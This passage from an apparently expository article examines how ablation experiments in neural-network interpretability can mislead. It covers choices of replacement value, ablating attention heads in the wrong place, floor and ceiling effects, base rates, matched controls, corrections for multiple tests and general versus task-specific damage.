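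Setting the register to zero does so much harm here because the later layers never received a zero register in training, so training did not shape how they respond to one. The mean can have the same problem. If a unit is near $+1$ for plural subjects and near $-1$ for singular ones, its mean of 0 is a value it almost never takes. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found neurons in the language model RoBERTa whose activations have two peaks, neither at zero. They proposed "peak ablation", which sets a neuron to its most common value.

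Even resampling can produce an unfamiliar input, because the new value may not fit with the activations around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives $(1, 0)$ and another gives $(0, 1)$. Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second input gives $(1, 1)$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ from the origin and so outside the circle. They show that the same can happen for any region except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

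Rejecting every intervention that takes activations outside their usual range would be too strict. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can nearly always be worked out from the others in its layer, so changing any single neuron creates a combination that practically never occurs. Whether this is a problem depends on the effect on later layers. Suppose the activation is $h + v$, where $v$ is the unusual part, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$. If $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and that layer's result is unchanged. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They call a case "pernicious" when the unusual activation triggers a pathway that the network does not normally use. An ablation may then lower accuracy as the researcher predicted, but for a reason that plays no part in the intact network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that real networks provide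 no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

### Optimal ablation

In 2024, Li and Janson proposed a way to bound this problem. They divide the harm from an ablation into "deletion", the loss of information about the current input, and "spoofing", the insertion of a value that gives later layers wrong information or puts them in an unfamiliar state. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete all the information c carries about the input, so if one does more harm than another, the extra harm must come from the replacement value.

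It follows that the smallest achievable harm is the best estimate of deletion. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the constant $a$ replaces the activation. A method that draws its replacement $A$ independently of the input has expected loss $\mathbb{E}[g(A)]$, and an average can never be lower than the minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(A)] \ge \min_a g(a) = g(a^*).$$

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" finds the constant that replaces a component's output by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. The paper tests this on the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling.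 By the paper's argument, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from using zero as the replacement value.

Optimal ablation has limits. Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain, since a component that always carries strong and exact information may have no neutral value, and that a fitted constant could bring out a mechanism the network did not previously use for the task, though they think this unlikely for complex tasks. The guarantee also covers only loss, not accuracy. If the score in the toy network is the log-odds of the plural verb, then by symmetry the loss is lowest when B is replaced with 0. Replacing B with 1 gives a higher loss but gets 90 sentences right instead of 80. A researcher who reports accuracy drops therefore cannot assume that optimal ablation gives the smallest drop.

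### How much the choice matters in practice

The choice matters most when researchers test a circuit, a set of components proposed as the part of the network that performs a task. They can remove the circuit and see whether the behaviour breaks, or keep only the circuit, ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both tests on the same circuits for individual next-word predictions, in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small:

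| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the circuit changes the prediction | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keeping only the circuit preserves the prediction | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The method made little difference to the first test but a large difference to the second. According to Oskin, the 33% arises because most of what components write at a given word lowers the score of the word the model finally predicts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes this effect, so the predicted word can score higher than it does in the intact model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) likewise found that scores for keeping only selected heads varied more under zero ablation than mean ablation, and suggested that these scores can reflect the removal of interfering heads.

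The choice between zero and mean ablation also affects how single components rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the damage from ablating each one, and tested how well this ranking identified "backup" heads, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation.

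But the methods sometimes agree. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared zero and mean ablation across six tasks and five language models. For circuits made of whole heads and feed-forward blocks, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuit. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads of Llama-3.1-8B, and performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. This gap is smaller than the variation between random subsets of the data.

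The split into $\mu_c$ and $\delta_c(x)$ suggests that mean and zero ablation will give similar results when $\mu_c$ is close to zero, because they then make nearly the same change. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most neurons in attention heads have activations centred on zero. When they ablated a random half of these neurons in Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Resampling from random or machine-generated text lowered it to between 17.9% and 27.0%. Before choosing zero ablation, it is therefore worth checking that a component's average is small compared with its spread, which is not true of register tokens or component A.

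### Removing the wrong thing

An ablation can also go wrong because the code doesn't remove the intended component. This mistake is easy to make with attention heads. A layer concatenates its heads' outputs into one vector, and a matrix called the output projection, $W_O$, turns that vector into the layer's contribution to the residual stream. Each number in that contribution can depend on every head.

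Take a layer with two heads whose outputs are single numbers, $u_1 = 3$ and $u_2 = 1$, and a projection that computes their sum and difference:

$$\begin{pmatrix} o_1 \\ o_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u_1 \\ u_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the next layer uses only $o_1 + o_2$. This sum equals $2u_1$, which is 6, so only head 1 contributes to it. Ablating head 1 by setting $u_1 = 0$ before the projection changes the output to $(1, -1)$ and the sum to 0. Setting $u_2 = 0$ instead gives $(3, 3)$ and correctly leaves the sum at 6.

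Zeroing the first half of the output does not ablate head 1. It gives $(0, 2)$ and a sum of 2, which still contains part of head 1. Zeroing the second half as "head 2" gives $(4, 0)$ and a sum of 4, so a head that does nothing appears to account for a third of the result. The mistake is easy to miss because the code runs without an error, and the correct and incorrect versions both refer to "head 1". The intervention has to act on the input to the output projection, not on what the attention layer returns. Pinier and colleagues and Li and Janson both intervene on that input, but the GPT-2 code that Huang (2026) audited in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* did not. Huang's audit also encountered the floor and ceiling effects described next.

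### Why accuracy is a coarse measure

Even a well-chosen ablation in the right place can have effects that accuracy does not register. Accuracy records only which verb has the higher probability, so it changes only when an ablation reverses the order of the two. Two finer measures use the probabilities themselves. The log-probability of the correct verb is $\log p(\text{greets})$. The logit difference compares the two verbs:

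$$\ell(\text{greets}) - \ell(\text{greet}) = \log \frac{p(\text{greets})}{p(\text{greet})},$$

where the logits $\ell$ are the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. The table applies these measures to four invented cases in which "greets" is correct. Each pair gives the probability of "greets" and then that of "greet". The rest of the probability goes to other words.

| Case | Intact | Ablated | Choice of verb | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
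|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.35 | right, right | −0.81 | −2.76 |
| Close call | 0.41, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.41 | right, wrong | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| At the floor | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.01, 0.70 | wrong, wrong | −2.30 | −2.46 |
| Both verbs less likely | 0.60, 0.03 | 0.06, 0.003 | right, right | −2.30 | 0 |

In the first case, the network loses almost all its preference for the right verb, but accuracy does not change. In the second, a negligible shift turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a test set consists of sentences like the first, ablating a very important component can leave accuracy unchanged, and if it consists of close calls, ablating a component that hardly matters can lower accuracy a lot. In the third case, the answer was already wrong. If a network gets every test sentence wrong, its accuracy is zero and no ablation can lower it.

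Ceiling effects may have influenced some of Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM results. The intact network was almost always right on sentences like "the boy near the car", and no single ablation lowered its accuracy on these sentences by as much as 10 points. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the ablations left the network's preference intact or weakened it without reversing it. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the gap in log-probability between the right and wrong verbs. Ablating the most important head in Pythia-1b greatly reduced the average gap, but the average still favoured the right verb, so an accuracy score could have missed much of the effect.

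The choice between the two finer measures also matters. In the last row of the table, both verbs become ten times less likely, perhaps because the damaged network now assigns more probability to an adverb. The log-probability falls sharply, but the logit difference stays the same because the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities has not changed. Conversely, if "greets" stays at 0.40 while "greet" rises from 0.05 to 0.35, the log-probability stays the same and the logit difference falls by 1.95. For a claim about grammatical number, the logit difference is usually the better measure because it is unaffected by damage that reduces both verbs' probabilities by the same factor, though log-probability is useful for detecting that damage.

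Whether an ablation lowers accuracy can depend on how accuracy is defined. Lakretz and colleagues compared only the two verb forms, so the last row would count as correct. Li and Subramani count an answer as correct only if it is the most probable of all possible outputs. By that rule, the ablated network would almost certainly be wrong, because "greets" has a probability of only 0.06.

A few extreme sentences can dominate the average change in log-probability, because a sentence's log-probability can fall without limit. Accuracy is less sensitive to them, since each sentence can add at most one error. A change in log-probability may also be too small to alter the network's answer. Reporting accuracy and the logit difference together, with the spread across sentences, shows whether an ablation had a small effect on many answers, a large effect on a few, or changed only the network's confidence.

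## Why does one component with a large drop prove little when many have one?

Suppose the ablation changes the right activations, the replacement value is sensible, and accuracy has room to fall. A researcher ablates an attention head from which a probe can read whether the subject is singular or plural, and accuracy on subject-verb agreement drops by 20 points. Whether that drop is large depends on how much accuracy drops when other heads are ablated. If ablating any one of a third of them also lowers accuracy by 20 points, a head chosen at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of giving the same result.

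### The base-rate argument

Call component c special if the network relies on it for the task in a way that it doesn't rely on most comparable components, and ordinary otherwise. Let $E$ be the observation that ablating c lowers accuracy by at least some amount $d$. Bayes' rule gives the odds that c is special once we have seen $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{special} \mid E)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{special})}{P(\text{ordinary})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{special})}{P(E \mid \text{ordinary})}.$$

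The denominator of the last fraction is the share $q$ of ordinary components whose ablation lowers accuracy by at least $d$. The numerator is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the observation multiplies the odds by at most $1/q$.

Take prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, which might suit a component that a probe has already picked out. If 30% of comparable components show as large a drop, then $q = 0.3$ and

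$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{0.3} \approx 0.83, \qquad \frac{0.83}{1 + 0.83} \approx 45\%.$$

Even after a dramatic drop, c is more likely to be ordinary than special. In the LSTM with the two number units, only 2 of 1,300 units brought the network down to chance. With $q = 2/1300$,

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 650 = 162.5, \qquad \frac{162.5}{1 + 162.5} \approx 99\%.$$

The size of the drop affects the calculation only through $q$. A 5-point drop that no other component matches can be better evidence than a 40-point drop that a third of the others match. Researchers don't know in advance which components are ordinary, so they must estimate $q$ from all comparable components or a random sample of them. The estimate is usually conservative, because any special components included raise it.

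Large drops can be very common. Zhou and colleagues ablated each unit of an image classifier and recorded its largest accuracy drop in any class. In one layer, this drop exceeded 10 points for more than half the units, so a 10-point drop can't double the odds that a unit encodes the probed variable. In language models, effects often spread over many heads. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measures how far ablating each head reduces a model's preference for an option with the right name over one that fits the description. The ten heads with the largest effects account for 29% of the summed positive effect and the top twenty for 44%, so any of the twenty could be the subject of a case study.

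A posterior of 99% means that the network almost certainly depends on c for the task. It also doesn't show whether the network depends on Z, the grammatical number that c carries.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

The classic warning on both points comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of brain research to a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor. Engineers understand this chip completely, so one can check whether a method finds the right answer. In the lesion experiment, they removed transistors one at a time and tested whether the processor could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

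The chip has 3,510 transistors. Removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 had no effect. Accounts of the study differ on what 1,565 refers to, but the paper states explicitly that these are the transistors the games can do without, and Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports the same. By subtraction, removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games.

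If removing a transistor stops Donkey Kong, removing any of at least 1,560 others, about 44% of the chip's 3,510, would do the same. The result therefore raises prior odds of 1 to 4 to at most 0.56 to 1, a probability of 36%. Of the 385 transistors whose removal stopped some games but not all, some stopped only one game, which is rare enough to pass the base-rate test. But Jonas and Kording call the finding of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and one that matters for one game and not another may show a different pattern with new games.

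In the preprint, Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote that one might conclude such transistors are "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published version changed this to "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what a lesion can show. A lesion can show that the game does not start without the transistor, but not what the transistor does.

Critics replied that a chip is a poor model of a brain. Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading", partly because brains have far more redundancy, so other circuits can compensate when one fails. Trained networks have redundancy too, and the share of components that are fatal to remove is often far below 44%. This somewhat weakens the part of the warning based on how common fatal components are, but not the other part, since the transistors that stopped only a single game were rare. Jonas and Kording also suggest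 that lesions might have been more informative if the processor had been repeating one mathematical operation, which is a reason to test agreement on sentences that require little else.

### Counting all the heads

Suppose researchers probe and ablate all 144 heads of a small model. They find 40 heads with large drops and 12 heads that carry Z. Four heads do both. The counts are invented:

| | Carries Z | Does not carry Z | Total |
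|---|---|---|---|
| Large drop | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| No large drop | 8 | 96 | 104 |
| Total | 12 | 132 | 144 |

A paper about the four heads in the top left would look convincing. It would have four separate examples of a component that encodes the variable and damages the task when ablated. But if carrying Z had nothing to do with having a large drop, we would still expect

$$\frac{40 \times 12}{144} \approx 3.3$$

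heads to do both. Four or more would turn up about 44% of the time. Large drops occur in 33% of the heads that carry Z and 27% of the heads that don't, so these data show no association. It would take an overlap of seven heads for chance to become an unlikely explanation, with a probability of about 2%.

Any of the four heads may still use Z, but the table shows that passing both tests doesn't prove it, since about three heads would pass both anyway.

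Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, ran a test of this kind on 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. One score measured how strongly each head attends to matching words in 95 English sentences. The other measured how much zeroing each head alone damaged performance on tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits and adding binary numbers. Bektursun had attached small layers to the frozen model and trained them on these tasks. Five heads ranked first or second for damage on at least one task. Four of these five were among the 38 heads with the highest word-matching scores, and the probability that at least four would be there by chance is 0.6%.

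Bektursun's headline figure of 0.13% is lower, but it covers only the four heads that passed, not the fifth, which ranked 114th of 192 for word matching. Allowing for the other scores and cut-offs Bektursun might have chosen raises the figure to 1.3%. There seems to be an association here, unlike in the invented table, but it doesn't show that the heads carry the information the tasks require. When Bektursun inserted a head's output from one input into the run on another, the network never gave the first input's answer more often than chance.

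### What to compare a component with

The same study shows how much a conclusion can depend on the control. Bektursun built an agent around layer 26 of Gemma and trained it on a simulated cube-moving task. Zeroing head 28, one of the four, lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%. Zeroing a control head from the same layer, with a low word-matching score, lowered it to 46.7%. Head 28 seems unusually important because zeroing it caused a 53-point drop, compared with 17 points for the control.

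Bektursun then zeroed every head in the layer. The average drop was 26 points, three heads had larger drops than head 28, and the control head ranked 23rd of 32. Comparing head 28 with a single control had made it look more unusual than it was. With $q = 4/32$, prior odds of 1 to 4 rise to at most 2 to 1, or 67%. The ranking is also rough, because Bektursun tested each head on only 30 attempts, and zeroing each of the three heads ranked above head 28 caused just one or two more failures than zeroing head 28 did. Within the layer, heads with higher word-matching scores tended to do less harm when zeroed, the opposite of what we would expect if word matching explained the damage.

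A matched control should resemble the chosen component in whatever affects the drop but is irrelevant to the claim, such as the number of components, their layer, and how strongly they write to the residual stream. When Bektursun matched the control to head 28 by the size of its activations, ablating head 28 caused a drop 2.8 times as large as ablating the control. Matching by the size of the output weights reduced this ratio to 1.2. However, a head may have large output weights because it does important work, in which case a control with equally large weights hides part of the difference being measured. It is best to report several kinds of match so that readers can see how the result changes.

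Control sets are more informative than a single control head because they give a distribution. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* and the study of the LSTM's short-range units both compared chosen components with random groups of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to connections inside a circuit. It adds a random path, which it assumes the circuit doesn't need, and then removes one of that path's connections. Repeating this many times shows how much performance changes when an unimportant connection is removed. Removing one of the circuit's original connections has to change performance by more than that.

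### The same amount of damage in the same place

Comparing components doesn't rule out that one has an unusually large drop because any disturbance at its place in the network lowers accuracy. One can test this by applying a different disturbance at the same place.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this for a family of image classifiers. MambaVision's blocks combine information from different parts of an image, some through attention and others through a recurrent mechanism called Mamba. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$ is the same as adding $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia compared this with adding $\Pi\Delta$, where $\Pi$ shuffles the channels, the separate numbers that make up the vector. The shuffled change has exactly the same length, $\lVert \Pi\Delta \rVert = \lVert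 \Delta \rVert$, and enters at the same point, but its direction no longer has anything to do with what the block computed. They call the difference the content effect:

$$C = \text{accuracy with the shuffled change} - \text{accuracy with the real ablation}.$$

If $C$ is positive, the real ablation does more harm, and the content of the block matters beyond the size of the disturbance.

In the smallest model, a block labelled L2B4 had the largest drop of all twelve. A standard analysis would call it the most important block:

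| Change to block L2B4 | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Real mean ablation | 1.13 |
| Same change with channels shuffled, average of ten shuffles | 1.29 |
| Same change with random signs flipped, average of three draws | 1.35 |

The drop from the real ablation is statistically significant, with a p-value below $10^{-38}$ over 50,000 images. But a shuffled disturbance, whose direction was scrambled, did at least as much damage. L2B4 also received the largest disturbance relative to the residual stream, and among the attention blocks, damage from the shuffled disturbances rose almost exactly in line with that relative size. The $q$ in the base-rate argument is therefore close to 1 for this block if we compare the ablation with other disturbances of the same size.

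Blocks where real ablation did the most damage also tended to be those where shuffled ablation did the most, with a correlation of 0.83 across the twelve blocks. After correction for multiple tests, real ablation did more damage than shuffled ablation in only one block, by 0.19 points. The method can detect content, since real ablations did more damage than shuffled ones in two classifiers that use only attention, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point in Swin-T.

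The comparison needs care because ablating a block in MambaVision lowers accuracy only slightly, by 0.34 points on average in the smallest model, against 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Relative to these drops, MambaVision's content effects on accuracy are about as large as Swin-T's but far smaller than DeiT-Small's. Shuffling can also be too harsh a control, since it may move large values into channels that are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real ablation by 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore added the sign-flip version, which preserves the size of every channel's change. The number of shuffles also matters. The first block of Swin-T had a content effect of 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

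L2B4 may still compute something useful. When Kousar and Zia ablated all six attention blocks together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 points for shuffled changes that preserved the alignment between the blocks' disturbances. The difference is clear evidence that the content of the blocks matters as a group, but the drop for L2B4 alone gave almost no evidence that its own content does.

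### Choosing a head because of its drop

In the calculation above, a probe had picked the component before anyone ablated it. Researchers often instead ablate every head and report the one with the largest drop. The base-rate calculation doesn't work then, because some head always has the largest drop. Among 144 heads, only that head has a drop that large, so $q = 1/144$. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the calculation would give a 97% probability that the head is special, even if all the differences between heads were noise.

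The largest observed drop should be compared with the largest drop that chance would produce. Suppose 144 heads do nothing for the task, and the test set is so small that their measured drops vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest drop will average about 8 points. Among 1,300 units, it will average about 10, which is far below the 33-point drop in the LSTM.

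Held-out selection deals with the noise by choosing components on one set of examples and measuring their drops on another. If a head ranked first by luck, its large drop will tend to disappear on the new examples. But the heads' true effects also differ, and new examples don't remove those differences. The top head in any sweep will have a larger drop than a typical head because it was selected for having the largest drop.

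Huang's GPT-2 audit includes nearly all these checks. The audited code for GPT-2 small ablated heads after the output projection instead of before it, so it never ablated the heads it reported on. Huang corrected this and compared the two versions on a copying task, in which each prompt contained four random words and then the first three again, and the model had to supply the fourth. The two versions' effects across the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

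Accuracy was also a poor measure because GPT-2 small was near the ceiling on the copying prompts (99.5% right) and at the floor on the simple additions used as a comparison task (0% right). Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Huang split 200 copying prompts in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured them on the other. Three of the five were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 1,000 more sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. The effect of a set is the average over its heads, each ablated alone:

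| Heads | Average loss on held-out prompts (nats) | Middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Sets matched by layer | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A loss of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third, and a loss of 0.029 nats cuts it by 3%. None of the control sets reached 0.412. A Monte Carlo p-value is usually $(k+1)/(B+1)$, where $k$ of $B$ draws match or exceed the result, so $p = 1/1001 \approx 0.001$ for each kind of control.

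This shows that the five heads did not rank highest by luck. It is weaker evidence that they are special, because the control sets were drawn at random rather than selected for their effect. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on the two halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974. There are about 481 million possible sets of five heads, and with such a stable ranking, the top five will cause a larger drop than 1,000 random sets in almost any network whose heads differ at all. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than the p-value. A stricter control would use the same selection process for the comparison set, for example by disturbing every head with a shuffled change of matched size, choosing the five most harmful disturbances on one half of the data, and measuring their effect on the other.

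Huang also asked whether the damage was specific to copying. Ablating the chosen heads did 0.139 nats more damage on copying than on addition, but the damage on addition was still about two thirds as large, even though accuracy there had shown no effect. Random sets gave an average difference of 0.011 nats, and a difference at least as large as the chosen heads' would arise by chance 7.8% of the time. Huang then ran a larger version with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. Ablating the five heads again hurt copying more than ablating the controls did, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads, the same procedure gave a difference of 0.492 nats ($p = 0.001$). The evidence for specificity is therefore good in DistilGPT2 and poor in the larger model, although in both models ablating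 the chosen heads clearly did more damage than ablating random ones.

### Testing many components at once

Reporting a p-value for each head can also mislead, because if a researcher tests 144 heads that have no effect, each at the 5% level, about seven will appear significant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Without a correction for the number of brain locations tested, the standard analysis found locations whose activity was related to the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect in a language model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Several directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at $p < 0.05$.

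The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, 0.05 becomes 0.00035. The Holm correction, which Kousar and Zia used, is somewhat less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/144$, the next with $0.05/143$, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The p-value from a Monte Carlo test with $B$ draws can never be less than $1/(B+1)$, so no single head could pass a Bonferroni correction for 144 tests with fewer than 2,879 draws. With 1,000 draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. Huang tested the five chosen heads as one set, so that test did not need a correction for the number of heads.

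Correcting for multiple tests protects only against chance. The drop for block L2B4 would pass any such correction, but shuffled changes still reproduced it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly says of its own example that correction is enough for random correlations, but that the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than those in a network with random weights. It recommends comparing results with a range of such alternatives, including networks with only some layers randomised.

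### A single input is also a single example

Papers sometimes show the effect of an ablation on one well-chosen sentence. A component can matter a great deal for that sentence and little for others of the same kind. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much such effects vary. They worked with edges, the connections between components, and with replacement activations from a second input. For an edge $e$, an input $x$ and an altered input $x'$, the score is

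$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where $M_e$ is the activation that passes along the edge and $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference. They computed these scores exactly in GPT-2 small, on standard tasks such as choosing the right name or a later year, and divided the standard deviation of each edge's scores by the size of their mean. This ratio was often about 0.5.

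If the scores followed a normal distribution, a ratio of 0.5 would put about one input in three at least 50% above or below the average effect. An average over 100 independent inputs would have a standard error of about 5%. Scores vary more with edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates them from gradients, and the ratio often exceeds 1. At a ratio of 1, about one input in six would give an effect with the wrong sign.

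Some of this variation comes from the network itself. A component may affect the output only on certain inputs, and averaging over all inputs would hide that effect, just as averaging over 365 classes hid the effect of the unit that responds to beds. Showing the spread across inputs is better than showing the result for one sentence or the mean.

Whole circuits vary too. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original inputs with replacement, and searched for a circuit on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts instead gave more stable circuits, with an average of 0.799. They tentatively suggest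 calling a circuit stable only if the average is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

They don't claim that an unstable circuit is a false one. Their index counts trivial and vital edges equally, so a circuit could appear unstable even if its most important edges stay the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) goes further and finds that circuits with different structures can implement the same computation. Different lists of edges may therefore amount to the same explanation, though a claim about any particular edge is still shaky.

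### What a case study can do

Researchers who study one component in depth can reasonably reply that a single case is enough to show that something exists. If someone doubts that a single unit can carry a subject's number past an intervening noun, one such unit settles the question, whatever the value of $q$. Lakretz and colleagues also had evidence besides the size of the drop, since the gates and outgoing weights of the number units provided separate evidence of how the units work. Close study of one component also gives researchers ideas worth testing, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts such exploratory work from its statistical requirements.

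The reply is sound for claims about what exists and for new hypotheses, but not for claims about how a network generally performs a task. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that proving something exists rarely shows whether it matters to how the network functions. If a case study began with a search over 144 heads, its conclusion also needs to be tested on new data, because a hypothesis will nearly always fit the data it came from.

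In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts made of repeated letters and searched for heads that made the model's choice between two answer words depend on how often each letter appeared. For one arrangement of the letters, ablating a single head removed 91% of the effect, compared with 2% for random heads from the same layer. But the overall effect in this arrangement was small, and because the prompts were fixed, they evaluated the head on the same inputs they had used to select it.

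Li and colleagues later used a different task, in which the model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and answered yes or no to whether one state had more support than the other. They ablated eight heads that they had selected using only letter prompts with yes-or-no answers. This lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 points on average, compared with 0.8 for random sets of the same size from the same layers. The reports task played no part in selecting the heads, so luck in that selection can't explain the gap. However, the random sets did not match the chosen heads in their importance for answering yes or no, so the gap could arise because ablating the chosen heads damages any yes-or-no answer.

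## How can one tell that the drop concerns the variable and not general damage?

A component can matter far more than others of its kind and still have nothing to do with the subject's number. If ablating it makes a model produce gibberish, accuracy collapses on agreement and on every other task. Comparisons with random or layer-matched components can't reveal this, because the drop would be unusually large either way. To find out whether number is involved, researchers have to compare the drop across tasks, or across sentences with different values of the variable.

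### Neurons that every task needs

The most extreme cases of general damage come from Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They ranked a model's neurons by how much their activations changed when they added noise to the input. They then set neurons to zero one by one, from the top of the ranking down, until the model's perplexity rose sharply. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.9 to about 22,000, and the model could no longer answer "What is the capital of France?"

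The total failure on questions about capitals doesn't show that the three neurons store geographical facts, because performance on other subjects collapsed too. Qin and colleagues also tested this model and two others of about the same size on seven benchmarks, covering subjects including science, programming and mathematics. Every score fell to zero. One benchmark has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%. A score of zero therefore means that the models no longer produced answers the scoring program could read, which fits the strings of backslashes that some of them wrote. It doesn't show that any particular knowledge was gone.

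These neurons would easily pass a comparison with random ones, since zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only modestly. Qin and colleagues conclude that the neurons control core language processing and are not specific to a task. The benchmarks show that the damage is general. The claim that the neurons "control" language processing is less certain, because zeroing them may also do harm by giving later layers values that never occurred in training, as happened with the register tokens in image models.

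### Testing a second task

The simplest check is to measure the damage on a task that doesn't depend on Z. For agreement, tense is a good choice. After "yesterday the boy near the cars", the model should prefer "greeted" to "greets". This task uses similar sentences and also involves choosing between two verb forms, but the subject's number doesn't determine the answer. The table shows invented accuracies, in percent, for four components. Guessing gives 50.

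| Ablated | Agreement, singular subject | Agreement, plural subject | Tense | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 | 90 | – |
| c0 | 61 | 59 | 60 | c0 matters, but nothing suggests that number is the reason |
| c1 | 61 | 59 | 89 | Single dissociation: c1 matters more for agreement, or agreement is easier to disrupt |
| c2, compared with c1 | 90 | 89 | 60 | Double dissociation: c1 and c2 differ in more than the amount of general damage |
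| c3 | 90 | 35 | 89 | Errors follow number: ablating c3 disturbs the handling of number, or favours singular verbs |

Ablating c1 harms one task and spares the other, which is called a single dissociation. The same pattern can arise when an ablation damages two tasks equally but one task is harder than the other, so the result is not strong evidence that c1 is specific to agreement.

Suppose the network answers correctly whenever its margin in favour of the right verb is above zero. In each task, margins are normally distributed across sentences with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 1 on agreement and 3 on tense. Accuracy is then $\Phi(1) = 84\%$ on agreement and $\Phi(3) = 99.9\%$ on tense. An ablation that lowers every margin by 1 reduces accuracy to $\Phi(0) = 50\%$ on agreement and $\Phi(2) = 98\%$ on tense. Accuracy drops by 34 points on agreement and 2 points on tense, although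 the ablation changed every margin by the same amount.

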